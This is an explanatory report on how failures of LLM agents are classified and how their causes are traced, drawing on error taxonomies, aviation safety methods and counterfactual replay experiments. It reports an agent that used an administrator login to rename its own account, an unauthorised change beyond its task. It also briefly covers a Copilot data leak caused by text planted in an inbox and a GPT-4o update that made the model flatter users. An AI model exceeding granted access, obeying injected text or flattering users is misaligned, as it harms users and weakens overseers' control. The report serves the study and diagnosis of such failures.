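- **The agent's conduct.** In a plan adherence failure, the agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones. In an invalid invocation, it makes a malformed tool call. In an invention of new information, it introduces, alters or leaves out information without any basis in what it was given.
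- **A misunderstanding.** The agent may misinterpret a tool's output, or it may misread the user's goal and make the wrong plan.
- **Conditions outside the agent.** The user has not provided enough information, no tool exists for the request, a safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent, or a connection fails.

This list usefully includes conditions outside the agent. In the February 2026 version of the study, they account for 38 of the 115 failed runs, about a third. They also vary by setting, which can help developers. Blocked access was critical in 9 of the 44 web and file runs and in none of the others, while missing information from the user was critical in 8 of the 29 retail runs.

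Other categories are too broad or hard to tell apart. Omission and intrusion, which Hollnagel kept separate, both count as plan adherence failures, so a developer cannot tell from the total whether agents do too little or too much. In one retail run, the agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, which did not match the output of its product lookup. It may have misread the output or made the number up. Barke and colleagues' automated judge links such a violation to several possible categories, then chooses one and gives a short reason, but the published count includes only the chosen category.

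### Labels by module

The AgentErrorTaxonomy in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by which of five agent modules they belong to.

| Module | Error types |
|---|---|
| Memory | Hallucination, retrieval failure, over-simplification |
| Reflection | Misjudging progress, misinterpreting an outcome |
| Planning | Inefficient planning, ignoring constraints |
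| Action | Format errors, parameter errors, misalignment |
| System | Step limits, tool failures, environment errors |

The researchers labelled 200 failed runs from a household simulation, a shopping site and a set of general assistant tasks. Their method checks every step for errors and then identifies the critical error. *AgentDebug*, the later version of the paper, keeps the five modules.

A module label is most useful when the agent has a separate component for that module. If an agent stores notes in a database and searches them, a developer who sees the label "retrieval failure" knows which code to open. Many agents have no such component for memory or reflection, because a single model writes the plan, the assessment of progress and the next action in one reply. For these agents, "reflection" is a function that the coder infers from the text. The system module includes runs that exceed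 the maximum number of steps, but an agent can use up its steps by wandering aimlessly, and raising the limit would then only prolong the failure.

*CUADebug* (2026), a tool for computer-use agents, picks a suspect step, assigns it to one of five modules, and treats that module as the "causal source" when it guides another attempt at the task. It compares the screen before and after each action with what the agent intended. This can show that the agent clicked the control next to the right one, but the screenshots don't show whether it misjudged the position or confused the two controls.

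Bi and colleagues are more careful. They sort ten modes by where the failure *manifests*:

- **Reasoning:** wrong context, instruction unfollowing, insufficient context, context miss.
- **Control-flow:** termination miss, premature termination, step loop.
- **Action:** action mismatch, invocation issue, execution failure.

Most of these only describe behaviour. Insufficient context is an exception, because it means the model's input lacked essential information. Classing it under reasoning is odd, since a model could reason flawlessly from incomplete input and still fail. But Bi and colleagues do separate it from context miss, where the agent overlooked information in its history. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction.

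A scheme meant to separate errors by mechanism may still separate them by manifestation. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assigns one primary fault to each faulty stretch of a trajectory and distinguishes errors that look similar but differ in mechanism. For example, it separates failing to verify whether evidence exists from using an inapplicable source. In the older vocabulary, the first is an omission and the second is a "wrong object". Both errors are visible in the record, but why the agent made them is still unknown.

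The resemblance between such schemes would be some evidence that they are valid if the teams had worked independently, but they read one another's work, and Bi and colleagues say that they drew on MAST. *Beyond the Leaderboard* nevertheless treats the resemblance as better evidence of validity than one team's internal consistency. Merging lists can also remove useful distinctions. The paper combines invented function names with wrong numbers of function calls because both concern identifying tools. Checking names against a list of available tools would catch the first error but not the second.

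### Separate labels for fault, symptom and cause

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They sampled 385 of the 13,602 items and gave each a fault type, a symptom and a root cause, chosen from three separate lists. Two of the researchers worked through the sample in batches of 25 and settled unclear cases after each batch.

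The scheme has 34 fault types in four groups: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. There are also 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. The most common symptom is data and validation errors (80 cases). The most common root causes are mismatched data formats (101 cases) and dependency drift, meaning changes in outside software that the project depends on (79 cases). The symptom counts add up to 352 and the root cause counts to 361, so some of the 385 items seem to have no entry in one field or the other. Separate fields let people record one and leave the other blank, a sensible option that a single list does not offer.

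Separate lists also make it possible to ask how often a symptom goes with a cause. Shah and colleagues measure this by *confidence*, which for a rule *X* → *Y* is

confidence(*X* → *Y*) = (cases with both *X* and *Y*) / (cases with *X*).

Of 28 dependency installation errors, 26 had dependency drift as their root cause, a confidence of 93%. Of 24 "agent behaviour anomalies", 12 had "state management complexity" as their root cause, a confidence of 50%. The overall shares of the two causes were 22% and 14%, so each cause was roughly four times as common with its symptom as it was overall.

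A rule that predicts symptoms from faults can be less accurate in reverse. Shah and colleagues report that 61% of structured data errors show up as data and validation errors, and they offer such rules to help trace symptoms back to faults. But only 28 of the 80 data and validation errors came from structured data errors, so a developer who saw the symptom and assumed this fault would be correct about 35% of the time.

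Shah and colleagues stress that the rules describe what occurs together and don't establish causation. Some rules also come close to the circularity that Dekker complained about. For example, they link "unhandled exceptions" to "error propagation failures", but an unhandled exception is more or less by definition an error that spread because nothing caught it. Many of the reports, however, include the code change that fixed the problem, which is much better evidence than a transcript can provide. In the agent framework Letta, different steps built the agent's state record with different fields, and later steps crashed when they looked for a missing field. That cause is specific enough to act on, but the category it belongs to, "state management complexity", is much vaguer.

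The approach works less well for failures that nobody can fix by changing a line of code. Shah and colleagues place only 24 cases under "agent behaviour anomalies", a symptom that includes repeated steps, role violations, loss of conversational context and poor coordination. This one symptom covers most of what Cemri and colleagues divide into 14 modes. One of the 145 practitioners surveyed about the scheme said that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong", which the scheme has no clear place for.

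Shah and colleagues classify loss of context as a symptom, but in MAST it is closer to a cause. Both uses are defensible, because the loss explains why an agent repeats its work and must itself be explained by something in the harness. So whether a label names a cause depends partly on what the coder is trying to explain.

### The Alex Turner run under five schemes

The table shows how a coder might apply these schemes' definitions to the main events of the run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner". The schemes' developers have not coded this run. MAST fits a little awkwardly because the run had only one agent, with language models playing its colleagues.

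| Scheme | Renaming the account | Writing to Mike Chen | Waiting for 81 turns | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Task derailment | Reasoning-action mismatch | Step repetition | All modes present, with reasons |
| Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | Plan adherence failure | Misinterpretation of tool output | Plan adherence failure | Every failure by step, one of them critical |
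| Zhu and colleagues (AgentErrorTaxonomy) | Planning: ignoring constraints | Action: parameter error or misalignment | Reflection: misjudging progress | Errors by step, one of them critical |
| Shah and colleagues | No suitable fault type | No suitable fault type | Fault in agent lifecycle and state; symptom: behaviour anomaly | Fault, symptom and root cause, here with the cause left blank |
| Bi and colleagues (AgentScope) | Instruction unfollowing | Action mismatch | Step loop | One decisive error |

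Although nobody disputes what happened, the critical step is hard to choose because it depends on the coder's rule and on which failure the coder is explaining. The run's headline label changes with that choice. Under the rule that Barke and colleagues use, the renaming qualifies as the critical step for the unauthorised change, because the agent never restored its name. To explain why the repository was never copied, the message to Mike Chen is the better choice, since the agent could still have asked the real Alex Turner after changing its own name. Bi and colleagues look for the failure whose later effects best explain the poor outcome, which also points to the message.

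The table doesn't include the administrator's login, which made the renaming possible. Shah and colleagues list "credential misconfiguration" as a root cause, but they meant it for credentials that stop an agent from connecting to a service, whereas this login gave the agent too much access.

### What a single label loses, and the case for one list

A coder who has only one label for symptom, location and cause must decide which of them to leave out. "Step repetition" records what happened but not whether the harness or the model was responsible. "Memory" records where the failure occurred but not the behaviour. "Loss of conversation history" suggests a repair, but the count doesn't show whether the coder guessed. Different coders will leave out different things, and symptoms, locations and causes can't be separated once the labels have been added up. Shah and colleagues could find the link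 between behaviour anomalies and state management only because they had recorded symptom and cause separately.

Still, a single list has advantages. Coding failures is already slow, and each extra field requires another judgement on which coders can disagree. A list also gives developers simple counts they can use. Cemri and colleagues compared two simulated software companies and found that MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the system design and inter-agent categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. A developer of MetaGPT could reasonably start by looking at how it checks its work, even before knowing the deeper causes. Requiring a cause for every failure also risks making coders enter one without evidence.

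These are good arguments for a short list, but they do not require a mixed one. A list of manifestations alone would be as quick to use, and its totals would at least count one kind of thing. MAST is close to being such a list. Its developers could rename "unaware of termination conditions" as "continues after completion", replace "loss of conversation history" with the behaviour a coder can see, and reserve "system design issue" for runs with evidence of a design flaw.

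## How far back a cause is traced

A design flaw has causes too. Suppose an agent repeats itself because its harness has no stop condition. The harness may have begun as a demonstration with only short runs, and the developer may have shipped it unchanged because a customer wanted the product that week. A coder could record any of these as the cause, or go on to ask why the customer was in a hurry. Every analysis has a stopping rule, written or not, that determines how far back the coder goes.

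### Where the search ends

Rasmussen (1989), in *The Role of Error in Organizing Behaviour*, concluded that the causes an analyst finds depend on the stopping rule, and that the rule depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst may want to explain the event, identify a responsible person, or improve safety. In the looping agent example, someone looking for a responsible person would probably stop at the developer. Someone who wants to prevent the next loop would stop at the missing condition, which is easy to add. Someone who wants to understand the event might continue to the deadline.

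Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, suggest giving up the term "human error", partly on logical grounds. One difficulty is that the stopping rule, which sets how far back a cause is traced, is always relative, so calling an error "the cause" means little more than that the search ended there. Fixed hierarchies of causes make this hard to see, because an analyst who works up through the levels stops at the highest one when the form has no further box, and may never notice having chosen a stopping rule.

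People also tend to accept something as the cause when somebody can fix it. *Application of an Improved Model for Accident Analysis* makes this a principle by separating causes that an organisation can manage from those it can't, and concentrating on the former because managers can change them. Defective design and poor government supervision are outside the organisation's control, and contribute mainly by influencing what happens within the organisation.

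Tracing a failure back only as far as a cause the analyst can fix is practical, but the result then depends on who the analyst is. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model can change the prompt and the harness but not the model, so its engineers will tend to find causes in the prompt and the harness. The model's developer might trace the same run to a gap in training. Both could be right, but their counts of failures by cause would not be comparable.

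### The four levels of HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is the best-known attempt to trace the causes of accidents beyond the person who acted. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) starts from the estimate that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. Most accident databases were not based on a theory of error, so it was laborious to work out from them what to change.

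HFACS is based on the theory of James Reason, who distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone at the front line, such as a pilot or a mechanic. A latent failure is a weakness elsewhere, such as a gap in training, that may lie dormant for years. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Both kinds of failure can open holes in the slices, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

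The scheme has 19 categories on four levels, as *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, an encyclopedia article, describes. In their usual form they are:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; communication and coordination; personal readiness |
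| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

The first level roughly follows Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Skill-based and perceptual errors are unintended. In decision errors and violations, the person meant to do what they did, but not to cause an accident.

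### ValuJet Flight 592

In 1996, oxygen generators caught fire in the forward cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed soon after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had loaded the generators without the caps that cover their firing pins during shipping. The details below come from Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, which relies partly on an account by the journalist William Langewiesche. The assignment to HFACS levels is only an illustration.

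The unsafe act was the mechanics' failure to fit the caps. The missing caps look the same whatever the reason, but the reason determines how the act is classified. A mechanic who forgot made a skill-based error, one who misunderstood the instructions made a decision error, and one who skipped the step because everyone skipped it committed a routine violation.

**Preconditions.** The second of seven steps on the work card told mechanics to fit a cap if the generator "has not been expended". The generators they were removing had *expired*, or passed their approved life, but many were not *expended*, so they could still fire. Other generators were both expired and expended, and the new replacements were neither. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from instructions in technical English. The card belongs under technological environment, which includes checklist layout, and the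 language difficulty belongs under communication.

**Supervision.** Seventy-two workers logged 910 hours replacing the generators, but nobody could complete the job as written because there were no shipping caps in Miami. Assigning it looks like a planned inappropriate operation.

**Organisational influences.** The lack of caps also belongs under resource management, and the workplace of "boss-men and sudden firings" that Dekker describes belongs under organisational climate.

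The causes of the ValuJet accident go further back than the organisation, which is the last level in HFACS. ValuJet supplied the work card and SabreTech employed the mechanics, so the analyst has to decide which company is "the organisation". HFACS has no level for the regulator responsible for both companies.

The purpose of an inquiry affects where it stops, as Rasmussen said it would. Prosecutors pursued the mechanics, and the editor of a leading aviation magazine approved, arguing that people need some fear of prosecution to do their jobs correctly. Anyone trying to prevent another fire would do better to stop at the work card or the missing supplies, because mechanics cannot fit caps that the hangar does not stock, however much they fear prosecution.

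### The charge that HFACS moves blame up a level

Dekker thinks HFACS repeats the fault it was meant to correct, because it moves the error "higher up" and the blame with it. Its entries for unsafe supervision include failure to provide guidance, oversight and training. These are judgments about what supervisors did not do, and they do not explain why the supervisors' choices made sense to them at the time.

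Dekker takes one example from HFACS's developers, who remark that after a fatal crash, the pilot's friends and supervisors often tell investigators they "knew it would happen to him some day". Investigators using HFACS would then count the supervisors' inaction as a further failure. But people say this when they already know the pilot has crashed, and nobody collects the same remarks about pilots who retire safely.

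The charge is fair against entries worded as failures. "Failure to provide oversight" is a supervisor's omission, a phenotype one level up, and it needs an explanation as much as the mechanic's omission did. The charge is less fair against entries that describe a condition. An investigator can record "No shipping caps in the hangar" without blaming anyone, and can check it against the stores. Dekker uses this kind of condition to explain what the mechanics did. His account also has a stopping rule, since it doesn't explain why the hangar had no caps.

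The same problem arises in systems with several agents. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues coded, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that answered never received the real question. Assigning the failure to the manager is an improvement, because fixing the other agents would not have helped. But "manager failed to pass on the task" again describes only an omission, and the developer still has to find out whether the model or the harness altered the text.

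### Accidents as interactions

A deeper objection is that analysts who use HFACS usually assume that influence runs downwards, from the organisation through supervision and preconditions to the unsafe act. *Semantic Network Analysis Using Construction Accident Cases to Understand Workers' Unsafe Acts* assumes this order before measuring how strongly the factors are connected, so its network cannot show a worker influencing a manager.

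In Rasmussen's own framework for managing risk, as *Designing System Reforms* explains it, decisions by governments, regulators and companies should be reflected in front-line work, and information from that work should inform decisions higher up. Accidents can happen when either of these fails to happen, or when people gradually adapt their work to outside pressures until the existing safeguards no longer protect them.

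In the ValuJet case, for example, a mechanic who feared dismissal might not have reported that the caps were missing, and managers who heard of no problem would have kept assigning the work. This can continue even when everyone performs acceptably by local standards. "Organisational climate" and "planned inappropriate operation" would each cover part of this pattern, but neither would cover the missing report.

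Analysts who take this view often use AcciMap, a method for drawing the contributing factors at each level and the links between them. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* summarises a study by Woolley and colleagues that applied AcciMap to 100 reports of serious injuries and dangerous incidents from five Australian construction companies. The study used seven levels, up to regulators and government. The links are a more important difference than the extra levels, which only move the point where tracing stops, since governments also have reasons for what they do.

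### The defence of Reason's model

Reason's supporters think his critics have misread him. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) argues against Dekker and the engineer Nancy Leveson. The essay, written for a volume in Reason's honour, is openly partisan, but its main argument is careful.

Leveson claimed that Reason's Swiss cheese model reinvents the domino theory that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich drew five dominoes: a person's ancestry and social environment, personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident, and the injury. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier should normally hold.

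This has consequences for the probabilities. If *n* barriers fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that they all fail together is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If four barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Hopkins says that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, and not really because of such extreme bad luck. Asking why the barriers were missing leads to organisational causes, possibly only a few of them. In that case the barriers are not independent, and multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

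Hopkins also rejects the charge that the model overemphasises human error. The model traces front-line errors back to the organisation, and it allows for accidents without any front-line error. For example, neither the *Challenger* nor the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster involved an unsafe act by the crew. Hopkins answers the complaint that the model leaves out systemic factors by arguing that organisational factors are systemic.

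The reply refutes the domino comparison. It is a weaker answer to the argument from interactions, because calling organisational factors systemic doesn't explain how pressure from managers and silence from workers reinforce each other. It also defends Reason's model, not HFACS. An analyst using HFACS can tick one category on each of the four levels without showing that any of them led to another.

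Hopkins notes that every accident has endless "but-for" causes, conditions without which it would not have happened. A worker's injury, for example, would not have happened if the worker had stayed home that day. As a stopping rule, Hopkins recommends concentrating on the but-for causes that someone can control.

Hollnagel and Amalberti are suspicious of this practice, but Hopkins thinks it is what makes the model useful. Accident investigators probably can't avoid doing something like it. The danger is that analysts may not say whose control they have in mind, even though that choice determines whether the inquiry ends with the mechanic, the contractor or the airline.

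### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a precedent and propose a counterpart for AI agents. In their proposal, cognitive errors are closest to the incident. These errors arise from system factors, which are the same wherever the agent runs, and contextual factors, which are specific to a particular use. The proposal lists the records an investigator would need for each kind of factor.

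| Kind of factor | What it includes | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data; learning methods; system prompt; harness code | System prompt; logs from each part of the harness; technical documentation; change logs |
| Contextual | Task definition; tools; information available to the agent | User's prompts; outside content the agent received; tool versions, permissions, state and errors |
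| Cognitive | Observation; understanding; decision-making; execution of actions | Reasoning traces; responses and actions |

Reasoning traces and actions can also provide evidence about the first two kinds. Investigators would need the exact model version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself, to reconstruct an incident.

Records of a run can change how a coder labels a failure. In one illustration, a customer support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. A coder who saw only the conversation might record a failure to use relevant information, but the tool's error log would show that the agent never had that information.

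Investigators can also trace a cause outwards when the nearest error is uncertain, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak. Ezell and colleagues could still identify a system factor and a contextual factor. The system factor was that the software around the model blocked neither the malicious input nor the disclosure. The contextual factor was that the attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read.

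The framework still has trouble with causes that interact. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have pushed the model toward flattery. An investigator who entered each change as a separate system factor would fail to record that the combination may have caused the problem.

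The boundaries between categories are also not firm. A badly specified reward could count as a system factor, because it is part of how developers trained the agent, or as a contextual one, because it encodes the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a remedy. This is Hopkins's principle again, and it is sensible for a single investigation, but it makes counting harder because two coders with different remedies in mind will put the same fault in different categories.

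The framework also traces causes less far back than HFACS does. Its outermost category is system factors, and it lacks categories for supervision and organisational influences. An investigator could record a defective harness but would have no category for the skipped review or the deadline that led to it. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and the two missing categories would be natural additions.

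Missing records can end the search even sooner. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements that it would store nothing. An investigator who starts more than 30 days after a failure may be unable to trace the cause further because the records have been deleted.

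### Final answers that no agent produced

Wang and colleagues found a clear example of a cause outside the agents while classifying runs from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human labellers had named the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in every run. In 58 "hand-crafted" runs, the team was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal.

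In many of these runs, the loop ended because the model provider's content filter rejected the orchestrator's request to assess progress. The experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that none of the agents had given.

Wang and colleagues searched all 184 raw records for this pattern with a text scan, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone classified the runs. They found the crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. Of the 26 runs, 25 ended with an answer from the script. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of those 25 and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21.

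The labels may still be right. A web-browsing agent may have made a serious mistake long before the filter was triggered, and the run might have failed anyway. Nobody has rerun these tasks without the filter to check. But the blamed agent did not produce the answer that the benchmark marked incorrect, and better browsing would not have prevented the crash.

The labellers had to name an agent, so their instructions fixed the stopping rule before they read any runs. A list of agent behaviours has the same limitation. A coder using MAST would probably record "premature termination", which describes the ending correctly but suggests that an agent gave up too soon. Barke and colleagues' scheme at least has categories for blocked access and failed connections.

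Even with wider categories, investigators must still decide how far back to trace a cause. The provider could adjust its filter, the harness developer could make the script report an error instead of an answer, and the benchmark's maintainers could mark the runs as invalid. Wang and colleagues recommend marking such runs and reporting them separately from agent errors. Otherwise, a program that learns to attribute the provider's rejection to the web browser will score well at diagnosing failures.

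Their own results also trace causes back only so far. None of the 95 origins they coded involved human or organisational control, because there were no people in the runs.

### Contributing factors in the Alex Turner run

The codes so far for the run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner" describe only what the agent did. A stopping rule that traces causes a little further back might be to record each condition that the trajectory gives evidence for and that the developers of the model, the harness or the benchmark could change. The table applies this rule, using the categories of Ezell and colleagues.

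| Contributing factor | Category | Support in the record | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's login for a task that only needed to read the staff directory | Contextual: tools | Strong: the agent used these rights to rename the account | Benchmark developer |
| No rule in the task brief against changing accounts | Contextual: task definition | Weak: the agent might have ignored one | Benchmark developer |
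| No check of the intended recipient against the conversation partner | System: harness | Strong: the message header showed the mismatch | Harness developer |
| No limit on repeated waiting | System: harness | Strong: 81 similar replies | Harness developer |
| Decision to rename the account | Cognitive: decision-making | Strong for the act, none for the reason | Model developer |
| Belief that Alex Turner had received the question | Cognitive: observation or understanding | Good: the agent kept saying that it was waiting for Turner | Model developer |

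The run had an overall budget but no rule for detecting when the agent was making no progress. The missing rule prolonged the failure but did not cause the misdirected message.

A but-for test gives different results for the two failures in this run. The administrator's login was necessary for the unauthorised change, but it was not clearly necessary for the failure to copy the repository, because the agent might still have written to Mike Chen and waited without it. A coder who lists contributing factors therefore has to say which failure each one contributed to.

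The waiting also resulted from how the harness's prompts and the agent's replies interacted. An agent that reread the message header, or a harness that reacted to identical replies, could have ended the cycle. Recording only "harness" or only "understanding" would hide this interaction, so the coder should enter both causes and note the link.

In HFACS, the login and the brief would resemble supervision, since whoever assigned the task also decided what the agent was allowed to do. That person may have given a new "employee" an administrator's account for convenience in building the benchmark or as a deliberate test of restraint. The trajectory doesn't show which, so a coder with no other evidence should stop tracing the cause there and leave the reason blank.

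## Testing whether a labelled cause changed the outcome

The contributing factors listed for the Alex Turner run come from reading the record. Without the administrator's login, the agent could not have renamed its account, but we can't tell from the record whether it would then have written to the right colleague. Researchers could find out by rerunning the task from the same point with an ordinary login. In this kind of experiment, called a counterfactual replay, they restore a run to an earlier point, change one thing and let the agent continue to see whether the outcome changes.

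### The decisive step

The human labels in the Who&When collection rest on an imagined version of this experiment. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if a trajectory *τ* fails and *Z*(*τ*) = 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake at step *t*, they imagine a second trajectory, *τ*ₜ, in which the agent acts correctly at step *t*, everything before it stays the same, and the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if

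*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive step. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. Other researchers dispute some of their labels.

The decisive step can differ from the origin, which is the earliest step at which the run deviated in a way that led to the failure. In the 88 Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues coded, the origin came before the labelled decisive step in 37, coincided with it in 40 and came after it in 11. When it came before, the median gap was three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption and an agent acted on it at the decisive step. In most of the 11 runs where it came after, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different fault led to the failure. The exact proportions are uncertain because these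 figures compare a model's coding with human labels, and nobody has tested either by replay.

The definition works well when a run contains one serious mistake, but it can miss both when there are two. Suppose an agent has to send a client a sales figure. It copies the wrong figure at step 4 and addresses the message to the wrong client at step 9. Either mistake alone would make the run fail, so correcting only one doesn't help. Under the definition, the run therefore has no decisive step, even though both errors matter.

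Zhang and colleagues might avoid this result, because they say the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means every later action becomes correct, then correcting step 4 also repairs step 9, and step 4 is decisive. But then, as long as the task was still possible, the first mistake in any run would be decisive, even a typing error that the agent fixed a moment later. It makes more sense to assume that later steps respond to the correction but may still contain their own mistakes.

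Suppose the agent copies the wrong figure at step 4 and, at step 9, skips a required check against the source that would have exposed the error. Correcting either mistake would save the run, so both steps qualify, and the rule selects step 4 because it came first. A developer might reasonably care more about the skipped check, because that check would also catch other wrong figures.

Runs with more than one fault are common. In 34 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. In eight of these, the second fault was in the harness.

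### How a replay works

A careful replay has seven steps:

1. Record the run, including every input to the model, every reply and every tool result.
2. Choose a suspect step and decide what result would count against the suspicion.
3. Restore the agent and its environment to their state just before that step.
4. Check the restored state against the original.
5. Change one thing, such as an action, a message or a tool result.
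6. Let the same agent continue several times, because a model's replies vary.
7. Restore the same state again without the change, let the agent continue equally often, and compare the success rates.

Researchers can restore a state by loading a saved copy or by rebuilding it from the recording. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuild it with SymTrace, which restarts the agents and intercepts each request to a model or tool. SymTrace returns the recorded answer if the request matches the recording and stops the replay if it doesn't. From the chosen step onward, the agents work with live models and tools again.

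Replaying a run reproduces failures more reliably than starting over. Across 536 failed runs on web tasks, the original failure recurred in 68% of complete reruns and 81% of replays. The advantage was under 10 percentage points when SymTrace rebuilt only two or three events, but about 26 points when it rebuilt at least nine. Even when SymTrace rebuilds the earlier events perfectly, the run can still continue differently. In one replay, Wikipedia returned an error for too many requests, though it had answered normally in the original run.

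### What researchers change, and what they find

Replay methods differ mainly in what they change and in how much success they require before attributing a failure to a step. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the plans and messages of a team of agents. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) substitutes a corrected version of one step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026, not the Shah of the bug-report study) has the same model retake a step without correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) has a second model choose one replacement action. Who&When Pro, a dataset described in *ReCast* (2026), instead turns successes into failures.

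| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What counts against the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | Everything before the edit | At least two of three continuations succeed |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | One step, which a model minimally corrects | All earlier steps | Any of three corrections succeeds |
| Shah | One decision, which the same model makes again | All earlier actions | The failure rate clearly falls, and no later step has this effect |
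| Who&When Pro | One error, inserted into a successful run | All earlier steps | The run now fails |
| Canale and Soulis | One action, which a second model chooses | All earlier actions and results | Success rises above the rate with the original action |

Ma and colleagues judge a diagnosis right, wrong or inconclusive. A model checks whether the agents carried out the edit. If they did so in at least two of three continuations and the run got little further, the diagnosis is refuted. In one such case, the diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it, and telling it to open the file made no difference. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, which the browsing agent had no tool to do. A pass-or-fail test would have counted this diagnosis as wrong too.

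Across three sets of web tasks, tests of 29% to 67% of hypotheses were inconclusive. The edits led to success in 17.6% of continuations on two of these sets, 27.5% on the third, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits solved three previously inconclusive cases. The missing tools had therefore contributed to the failures, and changing the coordinating agent's messages alone could not have shown this.

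Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, programming and web search, but two features of their method weaken this as evidence about causes. On the web-search tasks, the agent did not continue the altered run, and a model predicted whether it would have succeeded. The prompts for writing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web-search benchmark and 6 on the other. A correction that draws on the answer could rescue a run at almost any point, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the original step was at fault.

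Shah avoids this problem by adding no information. But when a model makes one decision again, everything after it changes too, so an unimportant early step can look influential because it gives the agent another chance at an important later one. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest qualifying step, so the two rules can pick different steps in the same run. In the skipped-comparison example, Shah's rule picks the comparison at step 9, and theirs picks the wrong figure at step 4.

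For faults that act together, Shah divides responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model decides again. With both original mistakes in place, failure is certain. With one in place its probability is 0.3, and with neither it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each step's share is

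½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The shares add up to 0.91, the difference between certain failure and 0.09. In a simulation with the same total, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for an irrelevant third step. If either mistake alone were enough to cause failure, the same calculation would give each a share of 0.245. Shapley values therefore assign responsibility even in this case, where Zhang and colleagues' definition finds no decisive step. So far Shah has tested the method only on simulations with known answers.

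Who&When Pro's developers already know the responsible step because they chose it. They inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, with 18 kinds of error. However, inserting errors may leave traces that natural failures don't have. *ReCast* doesn't discuss this, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies one system in the dataset whose recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A program could learn to look for that gap and would then seem good at diagnosing failures.

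### Success by chance

An agent may succeed on a second attempt although nobody has repaired anything. Suppose an unguided rerun has a 6.9% chance of success, and a researcher blames a step whenever any of five replacements leads to success. The researcher will blame an innocent step with probability

1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The 6.9% figure from Luan and colleagues is the share of failed runs that succeeded at least once in up to *three* complete reruns. If the reruns were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had about a 2.4% chance of success, and the any-of-five rule would wrongly label a harmless step as the cause about 11% of the time. In a long run with 20 harmless steps, that would still mean about two wrong labels on average.

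Requiring repeated success considerably reduces false positives. If a step that did not cause the failure has a 6.9% chance of success per attempt, it passes the any-of-three rule 19% of the time but succeeds in at least two of three attempts only 1.4% of the time.
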